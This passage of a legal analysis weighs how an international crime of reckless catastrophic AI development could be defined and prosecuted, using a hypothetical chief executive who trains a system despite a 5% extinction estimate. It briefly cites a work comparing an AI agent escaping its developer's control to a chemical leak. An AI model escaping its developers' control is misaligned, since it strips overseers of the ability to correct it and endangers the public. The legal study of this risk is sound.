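The panel chose recklessness because the statute's normal requirement, near certainty that the harm will follow, would have excluded too much. Völkerrechtsblog's *Mens Rea and the Proposed Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021) compares the required state of mind with that of a gunman who shoots a driver knowing that this endangers the passenger. On this reading, ecocide might include oil spills and nuclear meltdowns if the people responsible knew that such harm was substantially likely. Ecocide is therefore a much closer model for AI than genocide is.

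Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021) finds the mental element confusing. It argues that the panel's "knowledge" standard is really recklessness, and that "wanton" also requires the accused to be aware that the damage would be clearly excessive. Prosecutors could almost never prove this, because the accused would have to have judged their own project that harshly. The article suggests asking instead whether a reasonable person would know that the damage was clearly excessive. A comment on the ICC Forum objects that "wanton", "severe" and the panel's other main terms are too vague for criminal law.

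The four proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Conduct | Fault | Must harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | Creating or worsening an extinction mechanism | Intention or recklessness | No |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity, or trying to | Intention | Not if the crime covers attempts |
| Species-altering experiments | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo | Intention to do the act | No |
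| Ecocide | Unlawful or wanton acts that are likely to damage the environment severely | Awareness of a substantial likelihood of damage | No |

Lawmakers could also require no proof of fault. Polly Higgins, the British lawyer who campaigned for an ecocide law, favoured strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without intention, recklessness or even carelessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out a case for strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents create systemic risks. It compares an agent escaping its developer's control to toxic chemicals leaking into a river. Strict liability may suit fines under national law, but it would be a harsh basis for an international crime, because it would put a careful but unlucky developer in the same category as war criminals.

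### Four draft offences

Adapted to AI, each model would produce an offence something like this:

- Postericide: it is a crime to develop, intentionally or recklessly, an AI system of a type fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity.
- Omnicide: it is a crime to develop or use an AI system with the intention of destroying humanity.
- Species-altering experiments: it is a crime to begin training an AI system more capable than the limit set by treaty.
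- Ecocide: it is a crime to develop an AI system unlawfully or wantonly, knowing that there is a substantial likelihood that it will kill a large part of humanity.

Under the omnicide draft, a court would acquit the chief executive, who hopes that nobody will die. Under the draft based on Annas and colleagues, it would convict if the system exceeded the limit, regardless of the staff's estimate. This would shorten the trial, but it would also punish somebody who built a safe system above the limit. The second draft would suit a world in which governments had already agreed on a limit, but State A has not agreed to one.

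State B would have a good case under the postericide draft. The chief executive knew of the 5% estimate and went ahead, and a system that might kill most people is presumably fit to bring about near extinction. The defence would argue that the risk was justified, or that the staff's guess does not show what type of system this is.

Under the ecocide draft, a 5% chance that the system would kill all eight billion people may well not count as a "substantial likelihood", even though the expected number of deaths would be 400 million (0.05 × 8 billion). The panel gave no percentage, but its commentary also used the phrase "high likelihood", which seems a poor description of a 5% chance. A factory owner who ran a 60% risk of fatally poisoning 100,000 people would be much easier to convict under the same wording, although the expected number of deaths would be only 60,000.

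The draft considers the probability of harm separately from its size, but most people do not judge risks that way. Someone who points a thousand-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun is plainly reckless, even though the stranger will almost certainly live. A surgeon may run a 5% risk of killing a patient because the patient has agreed to it and stands to benefit, but the company has not asked the other eight billion people to accept the risk it imposes on them.

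State B could therefore replace "a substantial likelihood" with "a risk that is substantial in view of the number of people it could kill". It could also adopt the reasonable-person test that Opinio Juris recommends for ecocide. The chief executive would still need to have known of the risk, but the court would decide whether it was reasonable to run it. With these changes, the offence could apply to a 5% risk, but its definition would be vaguer.

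### Smaller risks, worse rivals and junior staff

If the staff put the risk at 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is still eight million. McKinnon mentions that the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. A hundred training runs with an independent risk of 0.1% each would carry the same total risk, perhaps within a few years. This is a good reason to prevent such runs. But nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the accused had knowingly taken the larger risk. A licensing system or a fixed limit on capability seems better suited to risks this small, unless the developer had skipped an easy and obvious precaution.

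A safety-minded developer might argue in its defence that it went ahead to stop a more dangerous rival. Suppose the developer's system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's would carry 20%. If the developer finishes first and the rival gives up, the total risk falls from 20% to 5%, and convicting the developer would be perverse. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the total rises to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.80). If the rival was otherwise certain to go ahead, the developer reduces the total risk only if it lowers the chance of the rival going ahead to below about 79%.

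A developer might argue in its defence that a more reckless rival would otherwise have built the system first. But competition often makes a rival hurry, and every company can tell itself that the others are worse, though they cannot all be right. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even the less reckless companies visibly do not have the problem under control. A court would probably treat the defence as a plea of necessity, which usually requires an imminent danger and no lawful way to avoid it. The developer would have to explain why it could not have reported the rival to a government, and might have a good explanation if no government was willing to act.

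The junior engineer who cleans data for the project and has heard about the 5% is a much less suitable defendant. The engineer knowingly contributes to the risk, so a broadly worded offence would apply, but cannot stop the project and is easy to replace. McKinnon expects large organisations to be the usual source of postericidal conduct, and in her interview she proposes holding "certain agents" responsible for what these organisations do. State B could limit the offence to people with the authority to start or stop the training.

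Governments also have a practical reason to spare junior staff, because they need them to talk. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". If the law threatened every employee who knew of the danger, people in Coxon's position would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

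Staff may also disagree about the risk. If nine researchers put it at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 20%, the median estimate is 0.01% but the average is about 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. A chief executive who really believed the nine may have a complete defence, because recklessness depends on what the accused actually knew. This rule also gives companies a reason to hire optimists and to avoid writing estimates down.

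A requirement to assess the risk before training would close part of that gap. The offence would then include going ahead without a proper assessment or hiding its results, both of which are easier to prove than a belief about extinction. Mackintosh, in *Can Ecocide Save the Planet?*, considers a similar crime for the climate, based on fraud or deception, such as spending money to discredit the science. It would cover fewer people, but criminal courts already deal with that kind of conduct. The chief executive could still avoid liability by assessing the risk honestly, publishing the 5% figure and going ahead with training.

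### What developers have said in public

Leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of the danger. In May 2023 more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reports that it called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes Altman calling artificial superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Elon Musk of xAI calling it "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

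A prosecutor could use such statements as evidence of awareness, since someone who has signed a warning about extinction can hardly claim never to have considered the possibility. The statements are weaker evidence about any particular system, because a person may believe that superintelligence threatens humanity but that next month's model does not. The staff's estimate in the hypothetical case is much better evidence than a public letter because it concerns the system they are training.

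The defence might even say that the warnings were publicity. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the world governs it, and Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If these critics are right, the warnings are weaker evidence of what executives believe. This defence would be very damaging to an executive, though, because it amounts to admitting that they exaggerated the danger when speaking to investors and governments.

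Developers would more naturally answer that they take precautions. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reports that Altman and two colleagues proposed cooperation among the leading companies, more technical research and an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes one developer's testimony to the US Congress that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests during development and before release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of powerful models, according to an editor's note on Stoller's essay.

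This is a serious answer, since a developer who tests carefully and stops when the results are bad may not be taking an unjustified risk. But calling for regulation is different from taking a precaution, just as a driver who campaigns for lower speed limits can still be speeding. The most important question for a court would be how much risk remained after the precautions. If the staff's 5% estimate already includes the effect of the safety work, the chief executive cannot use that work to lower the estimate again.

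Using public warnings as evidence would also soon stop executives from giving them. State B could reduce the problem by relying mainly on internal assessments that the law requires companies to make.

### Whose estimate should a court believe?

Experts' estimates of the danger differ enormously. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The economist Dean Baker, in Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), thinks that even unlikely disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights, are millions or billions of times more likely than extinction. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but say people generally agree it is above zero. A criminal court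 might reasonably refuse to choose between these estimates, because it must be sure of guilt.

Baker nevertheless wants AI executives to face criminal liability. He imagines prosecutions that follow actual damage, such as falsified drug trials or ruined bank records. Both he and McKinnon use the comparison with drunk driving, but McKinnon would punish the dangerous conduct even if it caused no damage.

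The former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem (2026) thinks the tools to punish AI executives who threaten human survival already exist. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, written by a non-lawyer, is more doubtful about American law on reckless endangerment. It says that courts dislike speculating about what might kill people and prefer to stop conduct resembling something that has killed before, such as firing a gun towards a crowd or building a bridge with poor materials. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court that training a dangerous AI system is similar enough, perhaps by citing deaths to which chatbots have already contributed. Another online discussion, *Is it a federal crime in the US to develop AGI*, asks how much risk and expert agreement such a charge would need, which existing law leaves unclear.

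The best reply to the disagreement is that the court need not settle it, because the charge concerns what the chief executive knew and did, and they had a 5% estimate from people who understood the system. Suppose a contractor's own engineer warns of a one-in-twenty chance that people are inside a building, and the contractor demolishes it anyway. The contractor cannot defend themselves by finding another engineer who would have said one in a million. They might have a defence if they had asked the second engineer beforehand and had good reason to trust the answer. This reply works for the hypothetical case because the staff's view is clear, but it would work less well against most real companies, whose staff disagree with one another.

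### Large benefits

Developers can also argue that advanced AI might cure diseases and end poverty. The ecocide panel's test would allow this argument, and it deserves a fair hearing, because a law that counted only the dangers would have forbidden many useful inventions. But to outweigh 400 million expected deaths, a system with a 95% chance of going well would have to save about 421 million lives when it did. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so this is equivalent to preventing every death in the world for seven years.

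That comparison is the wrong one if the company could wait, though a very optimistic developer might accept it. If two more years of safety research would cut the risk from 5% to 1%, waiting would avoid 320 million expected deaths. Even if the finished system would abolish death altogether, about 120 million people would die during the two-year delay. The developer therefore needs to show that going ahead now is better than waiting, which is much harder than showing that AI is useful. If waiting would not make the system any safer, there is little argument for delay.

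Counting lives also ignores who has the right to accept the risk. The chief executive and the investors would receive a large share of the profits, while people in State B would bear the danger without having agreed to it. Annas and colleagues would leave the decision to a body representing everyone. No such body has that power, but a court could reasonably give less weight to benefits that the accused had estimated alone and largely for their own advantage.

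### One company among many

The company may reply that its training run makes little difference, because others would soon build the same thing. Climate lawyers also face this problem, since billions of people emit greenhouse gases. When a reader asked Mackintosh how ecocide could be a crime if everyone was guilty of it, she replied that the requirement of severe damage would exclude all but the really significant contributions. For a climate crime, she also suggests a threshold based on the quantity or share of emissions. McKinnon likewise does not regard ordinary people going about their daily lives as wrongdoers.

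The objection is weaker for AI than for the climate, because only a few companies can train the most advanced systems. In the example of the worse rival, the company's 5% risk raised the total risk from 20% to 24%. That increase represents 320 million expected deaths, so the company's contribution is large.

The company would have a stronger argument if its system and the rival's would fail for the same reason and in the same circumstances, because its own project might then add almost nothing to the total risk. An endangerment offence could still apply, because it covers creating a danger whether or not somebody else would have created it. Similarly, two drunk drivers who race each other through a town are both guilty, even if each can prove that the other would have raced anyway.

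## Why any state should have standing to judge

A well-drafted offence sets out what State B's prosecutor must prove about the chief executive, but it does not explain why State B should be the one to prosecute. The seriousness of the crime can't be the whole reason, since a state with no link to a serial killer's murders has no general right to try the killer. *A Criticism of the International Harm Principle* (Renzo 2010) describes the accepted view that even torture and rape are domestic crimes when isolated. The victim of a lone torturer may suffer as much as the victim of a crime against humanity.

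In *Crimes Against Humanity*, the philosopher Larry May describes watching a prosecutor overlook this kind of distinction at the Yugoslav tribunal in June 2001. When a judge asked what evidence proved genocide, the prosecutor replied, in effect, that the defendant's acts were especially gruesome and that the world expected the gravest charge. The judges dismissed the genocide charge, and May concludes that moral outrage alone cannot justify a prosecution. State B's prosecutor could easily make the same mistake, since most people would be horrified by the 5% estimate.

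State B has to answer two objections. State A will say that what a company does on State A's territory is no concern of State B's, and the chief executive will ask what right State B's judges have to imprison a foreigner. Philosophers have mostly discussed such objections with international tribunals in mind, so State B cannot use their answers unchanged.

### State A's objection

May starts from a presumption that states should leave one another alone. He bases it on people's need for a state to protect them and keep order, since there is no world government to do so. He takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a ruler who cannot protect the people loses exclusive control over their affairs. Hugo Grotius similarly wrote in 1625 that a king who sets out to destroy a whole people forfeits the kingdom. May's "security principle" therefore lets outsiders intervene when a state fails to protect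 its people's physical safety and subsistence.

As McKinnon explains, Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman reach a similar conclusion by comparing states with parents. They argue that outsiders may interfere with a state that fails to protect its citizens' basic rights, just as they may interfere with parents who badly mistreat their children. A state protects those rights adequately only if it "neither perpetrates nor permits" widespread or systematic violations of them. Altman and Wellman don't require the violations to cross a border or harm humanity as a whole.

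State A certainly permits the project, but it is less clear whether it permits a violation of rights, because nobody has died. Some philosophers defend a right not to be exposed to risk, but McKinnon is wary of treating security as something each person can demand from every other. She imagines that most people join the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, and stop having children, which would bring humanity near extinction within a century. If each person had a right against everyone else to be secure from that, people would seem to have a duty to procreate, which she finds hard to accept. She prefers to think of security as a public good that people need to enjoy their rights, whether or not it is itself a right.

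This leaves a small gap in the argument, because weakening a condition for enjoying rights is not obviously the same as violating them. At a 5% risk, the gap hardly matters. If a government let a company install boilers in every home, each with a one-in-twenty chance of exploding, it would be failing to protect its people even before any boiler exploded.

State A's objection that the project is a domestic matter is also weaker than the same objection from a government that massacres its own citizens, because the project endangers foreigners too. May thinks international prosecution is hardest to justify for crimes within one state and much easier to justify for crimes that cross borders.

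But when parents fail, the authorities usually send a social worker with defined powers rather than giving the child to the first neighbour who arrives. Altman and Wellman's argument removes State A's claim to be left alone, but it does not show that State B, rather than an international court, may step in.

### The chief executive's objection

In *Crimes against Humanity*, May allows that a state's failure to protect its people could be enough to justify humanitarian intervention, but he thinks a criminal trial needs further justification because the defendant may lose their liberty. *The International Harm Principle* (May 2004), a chapter of the same book, requires an injustice to the international community serious enough to outweigh that risk to the defendant. The crime must in some sense harm humanity. May compares humanity to a club, which has an interest in its members' safety because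 harm to them could damage its reputation or threaten its existence.

On McKinnon's reading, a crime harms humanity in this sense only if the attackers choose their victims for a characteristic such as ethnicity, and so ignore them as individuals. She accepts that this rules out her proposed crime of postericide, which endangers people because they are human, not because they belong to a group such as women or Catholics.

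McKinnon replies that this is a weakness in May's theory. Nobody would choose to have their basic rights violated, so every violation puts the victim into a group they did not choose to join, the group of victims. It is then unclear why only attacks on ethnic or religious groups should count as denying people's individuality. She also doubts that the idea of harm to humanity adds anything but rhetoric. She quotes Altman and Wellman, who say that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims, which is different from harming humanity itself. She would remove both ideas from May's theory.

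The first reply is broad enough to make a mugging a group-based crime as well. McKinnon can accept that, because Altman and Wellman's requirement that violations be widespread would still exclude the mugger. Her second reply gives up the idea of harm to humanity, which she could have used. That idea is obscure when the victims all belong to one people, but extinction would literally harm humanity. May's comparison of humanity to a club therefore supports a crime of endangering humanity better than it supports the crimes he wrote about, because a club loses more when all its members die than when its reputation suffers.

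McKinnon may also concede more than she needs to. According to Renzo, May counts a crime as group-based if the attackers target a group, or if they act for a state or similar body or to advance a state's plan. The head of a government AI laboratory might meet the second condition. The chief executive of a private company would not, unless the company was carrying out State A's plans or itself resembled a state. It would be odd if State B could try only one of them for running the same 5% risk, which counts against May's condition.

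The lack of deaths is less of a problem. Renzo notes that lawyers normally justify bans on dangerous conduct with the principle that justifies bans on harming others, and that May could do the same.

Luban (2004), in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity*, argues that human nature gives everyone an interest in repressing these crimes. People are political animals who cannot live without organised government, and a government can always turn on the people it is supposed to serve. Crimes against humanity are the worst form of this, which Luban calls politics gone cancerous. Since everyone lives under this threat, it is natural to conclude that anyone may act against the crimes.

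The company's project does not fit this account well. State A has been careless, but no government has used its power against anyone. A defender of State B could make a parallel argument that people can't live without technology that strangers build, and that some of it might kill everyone. That would establish a common interest in preventing reckless development, but not yet a right to punish it.

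Duff's theory suits the case better. As McKinnon explains it, a person is always responsible as something, for something and to somebody. An ordinary criminal answers to fellow citizens, as a citizen, for a wrong that concerns the whole political community. Duff extends this to the world, where people who damage the conditions for living together answer to humanity as human beings. On this view, State B has to show that the wrong concerns humanity as a whole, and recklessly risking everyone's life surely does. It doesn't have to show that anyone has died or that the company singled out a group. Renzo also recommends replacing May's emphasis on harm with accountability.

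McKinnon finds two ways to apply Duff's theory. The chief executive might be answerable to future people, or to people alive now, who owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for those who come later. The second is safer for a prosecutor, who would not have to argue about the claims of people who do not yet exist.

It is harder to say who may call the chief executive to account. Humanity, unlike the citizens of a state, has no parliament and few courts in common. In the version of the theory McKinnon describes, a court exercising universal jurisdiction has standing insofar as it expresses the human community's moral outrage. May's prosecutor in 2001 also thought he was speaking for the world. State B's judges know what people in State B think about a 5% risk, but they know much less about what people in Peru or Indonesia think.

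### Acting for the international community

*Universal Jurisdiction as Vicarious Jurisdiction* (Boe 2025) gives the fullest answer to this difficulty. Boe argues that customary international law itself forbids the core crimes, so the right to punish them belongs to the international community. A state that tries a foreigner for genocide exercises that right on the community's behalf. By "community" he means a legal order with identifiable rules, which avoids the objection that humanity is too vague to have interests a court can enforce.

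O'Keefe, by contrast, treats universal jurisdiction as part of a state's own power to make law. Boe thinks this describes state practice poorly, because states that punish genocide refer to a crime that international law has already defined. However, Boe's own theory assumes that international law can directly prohibit individuals from committing certain acts, which Heller doubts.

If Boe is right, State B has no jurisdiction. He writes that states cannot create new universal crimes alone, even if they believe those crimes would serve the international community, and that a state may not rely on universal jurisdiction where its own statute goes further than customary international law. He cites *United States v. Hasan* (2010), in which an American court held that universal jurisdiction is limited by the definition of the crime on which the international community agrees. By arresting the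 chief executive, State B would be acting for the international community without its authorisation. A treaty would not solve this problem on Boe's account, because he excludes crimes that exist only by treaty.

Boe's theory also has consequences for how a trial should run. In 2020 a court in Koblenz, Germany, was trying two members of the Syrian secret service for crimes against humanity. It refused to let Syrian journalists use its interpretation system, reasoning that German law required proceedings in German and that universal jurisdiction called for no special treatment. Germany's Constitutional Court ordered it to give them access, partly because Germany had jurisdiction only on the ground that the crimes affected the international community. Boe generalises from cases like this. A state that claims to act for the international community should:

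- let a more closely connected state or an international court take the case if it is able and willing;
- apply the international definition of the crime and not a broader one;
- give the defendant a fair trial by international standards, and perhaps forgo the death penalty;
- make the trial accessible to the people whom the crime affected; and
- act in good faith, without using the case for national advantage.

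If states ever recognised an AI crime, most of these duties would carry over easily, but openness would be difficult. The affected public would be the whole world, but the evidence might include the code or training methods of a system that could kill most people. A court could publish the staff's risk estimates and the emails about them while hearing the technical details in private. The public would then have to trust the judges about how dangerous the system was.

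### A threatened state

All these theories try to explain why a stranger may judge, but State B is not quite a stranger, because its own people are among those the system might kill. The Israeli judges in the Eichmann case claimed to act both for the law of nations and for the people Eichmann had tried to destroy, and State B could make both claims too. Since extinction threatens every country, perhaps any state could act on its own behalf without needing to claim that it acts for humanity.

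State B would find this claim much easier to defend in principle, because one need not believe in a community of all human beings to accept that people may protect themselves from being killed. The legal obstacle is still that the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction cover foreigners who intend harm, but not those who risk causing it.

A state acting for its own people could decide differently from one acting for humanity. Suppose State A offers State B free use of the finished system and a share of the profits if it releases the chief executive. State B could accept if it were acting only for its own people, but not if it were acting for humanity, because it would be selling a claim that also belonged to everyone else. Its ten million people are about one eight-hundredth of the eight billion whose lives are at stake.

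The claims also differ when the danger is uneven. If the system was likely to kill two billion people on other continents and nobody in State B, State B could prosecute only on humanity's behalf, not its own. This report's definition of catastrophic AI includes such systems, so universal jurisdiction is not redundant even if extinction threatens every state equally.

If every threatened state has its own claim, the chief executive could be acquitted in State B and still be arrested in the next country. Giving more than 190 governments separate rights to prosecute the same person would be hard to reconcile with any idea of fairness to defendants. On Boe's theory, however, all the states borrow the same authority from the same source, which supports a rule that one trial is enough.

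States routinely try spies and counterfeiters who have harmed them, so the usual distrust of a victim who sits as judge is not decisive here. But that distrust does suggest that State B should claim jurisdiction as a threatened state and still accept Boe's duties. It would then rely on a danger it can demonstrate, while giving up the freedom to bargain the case away.

### Whether other states should accept the verdict

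Governments might prosecute AI crimes to hurt their competitors. African states already complain that universal jurisdiction is applied selectively, and powerful states have a stronger motive to be selective about AI than about most atrocities, because convicting a rival company's chief executive could be worth billions to a domestic company. Boe's duty of good faith forbids this, but he proposes no body to enforce it.

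Selective enforcement does not make a guilty person innocent, just as a speeding driver is still guilty if the police ignored a faster car. But a government that prosecutes foreigners while funding a laboratory that runs the same risk at home undermines its claim to speak for humanity. A reasonable condition would be that a state may try foreigners for reckless AI development only if it enforces the same law against its own companies and officials. State B could easily meet this condition because it has no AI industry, but the United States and China would find it much harder.

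The objection about judges is more serious. Voters in State B who dislike how their courts treat dangerous technology can elect a parliament to change the law, but the chief executive and citizens of State A cannot. Boe replies that a war criminal belongs to the international community and has broken rules that were binding and foreseeable. This is persuasive for massacres, because the judge does not have to set an acceptable level of killing. A judge in an AI case would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and legislatures often disagree about that even for pesticides and nuclear power. State B's court would in effect be setting a safety standard for the world.

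State B can answer that the company's board, which is accountable to shareholders, has already decided that a 5% risk is acceptable for eight billion people. A public court that has to give reasons seems a less bad choice than a board that profits from the risk. A fixed limit on capability would also leave the judges less to decide. Still, this argument supports some public authority over the project, and it favours an international court over State B's if one is available.

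Other states may want the project to go ahead. Suppose State C is a poor country where diseases that the system could cure kill 0.5% of the population each year. If the system has a 5% chance of killing half the population and a 95% chance of curing those diseases, waiting more than about five years for a safer system would lead to more expected deaths in State C than accepting the risk (0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 5.3 years). Its government could reasonably prefer the risk. If State B has standing to object to the project because it is affected, State C seems to have standing to object to the prosecution for the same reason.

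State B's claim is somewhat stronger than State C's. State C may accept a risk for its own people, but it has no authority to accept one for State B's, and most people think that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to receive a benefit. A hospital, for example, may not take a healthy person's organs to save five patients. But nobody can run the project for State C alone. If every affected state must agree, the most cautious government can forbid a technology to everyone, including the people it would save. That veto would be tolerable if the project had a 5% chance of killing most of humanity, a risk State B never agreed to bear. It would be much harder to defend if the risk were one in a million, because State B and State C would then have an ordinary policy disagreement, which is no reason to imprison anyone.

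## Treaties that oblige states to prosecute or extradite

A treaty would ease State B's problem of authority, because governments would have agreed in advance which risks are criminal and whose courts may try the people who take them. States have done this for many other crimes. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) notes that treaties on aircraft hijacking (1970), aircraft sabotage (1971) and attacks on diplomats (1973) all require members to extradite or prosecute suspects found on their territory, a duty lawyers call *aut dedere aut judicare*.

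### Four steps

The usual model is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984. It defines torture as severe pain or suffering that somebody inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, with the involvement or consent of a public official. Each member then has to take four steps:

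1. Make the act a crime. The member must punish torture, attempted torture and complicity in torture under its own law, with penalties that reflect their gravity.
2. Establish jurisdiction. The member must let its courts try torture committed on its territory or by its nationals. It must also let them try any suspect who is present on its territory and whom it does not extradite, even if it has no other link to the crime.
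3. Detain and inquire. When a suspect turns up, the member must make sure that the person stays available, if the circumstances warrant it, and must immediately look into the facts.
4. Extradite or submit the case. The member must send the suspect to another state for trial or pass the case to its own prosecutors.

The fourth step doesn't guarantee a trial, because prosecutors decide as they would for any other serious crime and may drop a case if the evidence is weak. This leaves room for abuse. The notes of a *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), held at Cambridge, record a worry that a government might prosecute a friendly state's suspect without trying hard to win.

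The first two steps have to come early, because a government that delays them may find a torturer living in its capital and have no court able to try him, as happened in Senegal.

### Belgium v. Senegal

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and his government tortured and killed its opponents on a large scale. After rebels overthrew him, Senegal gave him asylum and he settled in Dakar. The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012) describes what followed. Victims filed a complaint in Senegal in January 2000, but Senegal had joined the Torture Convention without giving its courts jurisdiction over foreigners who tortured people abroad, so its courts ruled that they could not hear the case. Belgium, where some of the complainants were citizens, issued an arrest warrant in 2005 and asked for Habré's extradition. A Dakar court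 refused, ruling that a former head of state keeps his immunity. Senegal passed a law giving its courts the missing jurisdiction in 2007, then said that it could not afford the trial. Belgium sued Senegal in 2009.

Senegal objected that Belgium had no standing because none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes (International Court of Justice, 2012). The judges held that this did not matter because all parties to the convention share an interest in making sure that torturers do not go unpunished. Each party therefore owes the duty to all the others, and any of them may complain of a breach.

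The court found that Senegal had broken its duty to inquire, which applied at the latest from the first complaint in 2000, and its duty to submit the case to prosecutors. It ordered Senegal to submit the case "without further delay" unless it extradited Habré. The duty to prosecute did not depend on an extradition request, and lack of money did not excuse Senegal's failure to meet it. But the duty covered only torture committed after the convention began to bind Senegal in 1987, which excluded the first five years of Habré's rule.

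Andenas and Weatherall (2013), in *Questions Relating to the Obligation to Extradite or Prosecute*, note that this was the court's first ruling on the duty. The ruling is a strong precedent, but only for duties created by treaty. Belgium had also argued that customary law obliged Senegal to prosecute Habré for crimes against humanity. The judges declined to decide that claim because the two governments had not disputed it before the case began. They added that the claim raised "quite different legal problems".

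The ruling led Senegal and the African Union to set up a special court, which convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison.

### A duty among members

The court called the second step a duty to establish "universal jurisdiction" over torture, and O'Keefe uses the term the same way. But a power under a treaty differs from one under custom in ways that matter to State B.

Customary international law allows a state to prosecute a pirate or release him, as navies off Somalia often did. A treaty that obliges states to prosecute or extradite removes that choice, but it applies only once the suspect has arrived in the state. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, which explains a proposed treaty on biological and chemical weapons, calls this "conditional" universal jurisdiction. It finds little if any support in state practice for the "absolute" kind, which would cover suspects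 who are elsewhere.

The source of the authority matters more, because members of a treaty can give one another jurisdiction over almost anything, including conduct that the rest of the world considers harmless. This suits AI fairly well, since State B would no longer have to show that reckless development resembles piracy or genocide. But the treaty binds only its members, and the chief executive may come from a state that hasn't joined.

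### Nationals of states that stay out

The Torture Convention requires members to establish jurisdiction over a suspect who is present in their territory, and does not require the suspect's own state to be a member. Michael Scharf, an American law professor, argued in 2001 that members of treaties like this may therefore try nationals of non-party states, and that they had already done so. One of his examples was Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese militiaman who helped to hijack a Jordanian airliner in Beirut in 1985. American agents lured him onto a yacht in 1987, and a US court convicted him of hostage-taking, among other crimes, although Lebanon had not joined the treaty on hostage-taking. Scharf was answering his own government, which objected to the International Criminal Court trying Americans because the United States had not joined that court's treaty.

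Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. The objection is that two states therefore should not be able to give each other power over what a third state's people do at home.

Scharf's side can reply that a trial imposes no obligation on the absent state, which does not have to change its laws, arrest anyone or send evidence, and that governments routinely try foreign tourists for theft without asking their home states for consent. But those tourists stole in the country that tries them. When the conduct took place in the absent state's own territory, a trial abroad takes away that state's exclusive right to decide what is lawful there.

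The Yunis case is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Americans were on the plane, so the United States had an ordinary link through the victims' nationality, and the appeals court relied on that as well as on universal jurisdiction. Hijacking a plane and holding its passengers was presumably a crime in Lebanon too. The case shows that governments will tolerate the trial of a non-party's national for conduct that every country already punishes, but it is poor evidence that they would tolerate such a trial if the defendant's own government had allowed the conduct.

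The lawyers at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about where a state gets its jurisdiction over a suspect found on its territory. Some thought the treaty itself gives the state jurisdiction, and that an objection from the suspect's home state would be a matter of courtesy, not law. Others thought the state borrows jurisdiction from another treaty member with an ordinary link to the crime, such as the member where it happened. On that view, the source of jurisdiction is unclear when no member has such a link.

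The borrowing theory is more cautious and fits better with Heller's argument that states can pool only the powers they already have. But under it, State B could not claim jurisdiction in the most important case, where the company, its computers and its chief executive all belong to a state outside the treaty. Scharf's view is respectable, but a government that relied on it for AI would go further than any of the trials that support it.

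### Nuclear devices, germs and poison

States have already used criminal law against technologies that could kill on a very large scale. Three texts are especially useful models: the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005); the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), on keeping weapons of mass destruction from private groups; and a treaty on biological and chemical weapons that was drafted by the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group at two universities, but never became law.

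| Text | Conduct | State of mind | State programmes | Must a state be able to try a foreign suspect it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Possessing radioactive material, making or possessing a radioactive device, using either, or attacking a nuclear facility | Intent to kill, injure seriously or do substantial damage; for use and attacks, intent to coerce is also enough | Armed forces largely exempt | Yes |
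| Resolution 1540 | Making, developing, acquiring, possessing, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Left to national law | Exempt | No |
| Harvard Sussex draft | Developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using biological or chemical weapons | Knowledge | Covered, apart from permitted work such as defence research | Yes, though its drafters' commentary is less clear |

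The Nuclear Terrorism Convention, in force since July 2007, makes it an offence to build a radioactive bomb with intent to kill, even if the bomb is never used. This helps State B because it shows that states will oblige one another to prosecute people who have not yet hurt anyone.

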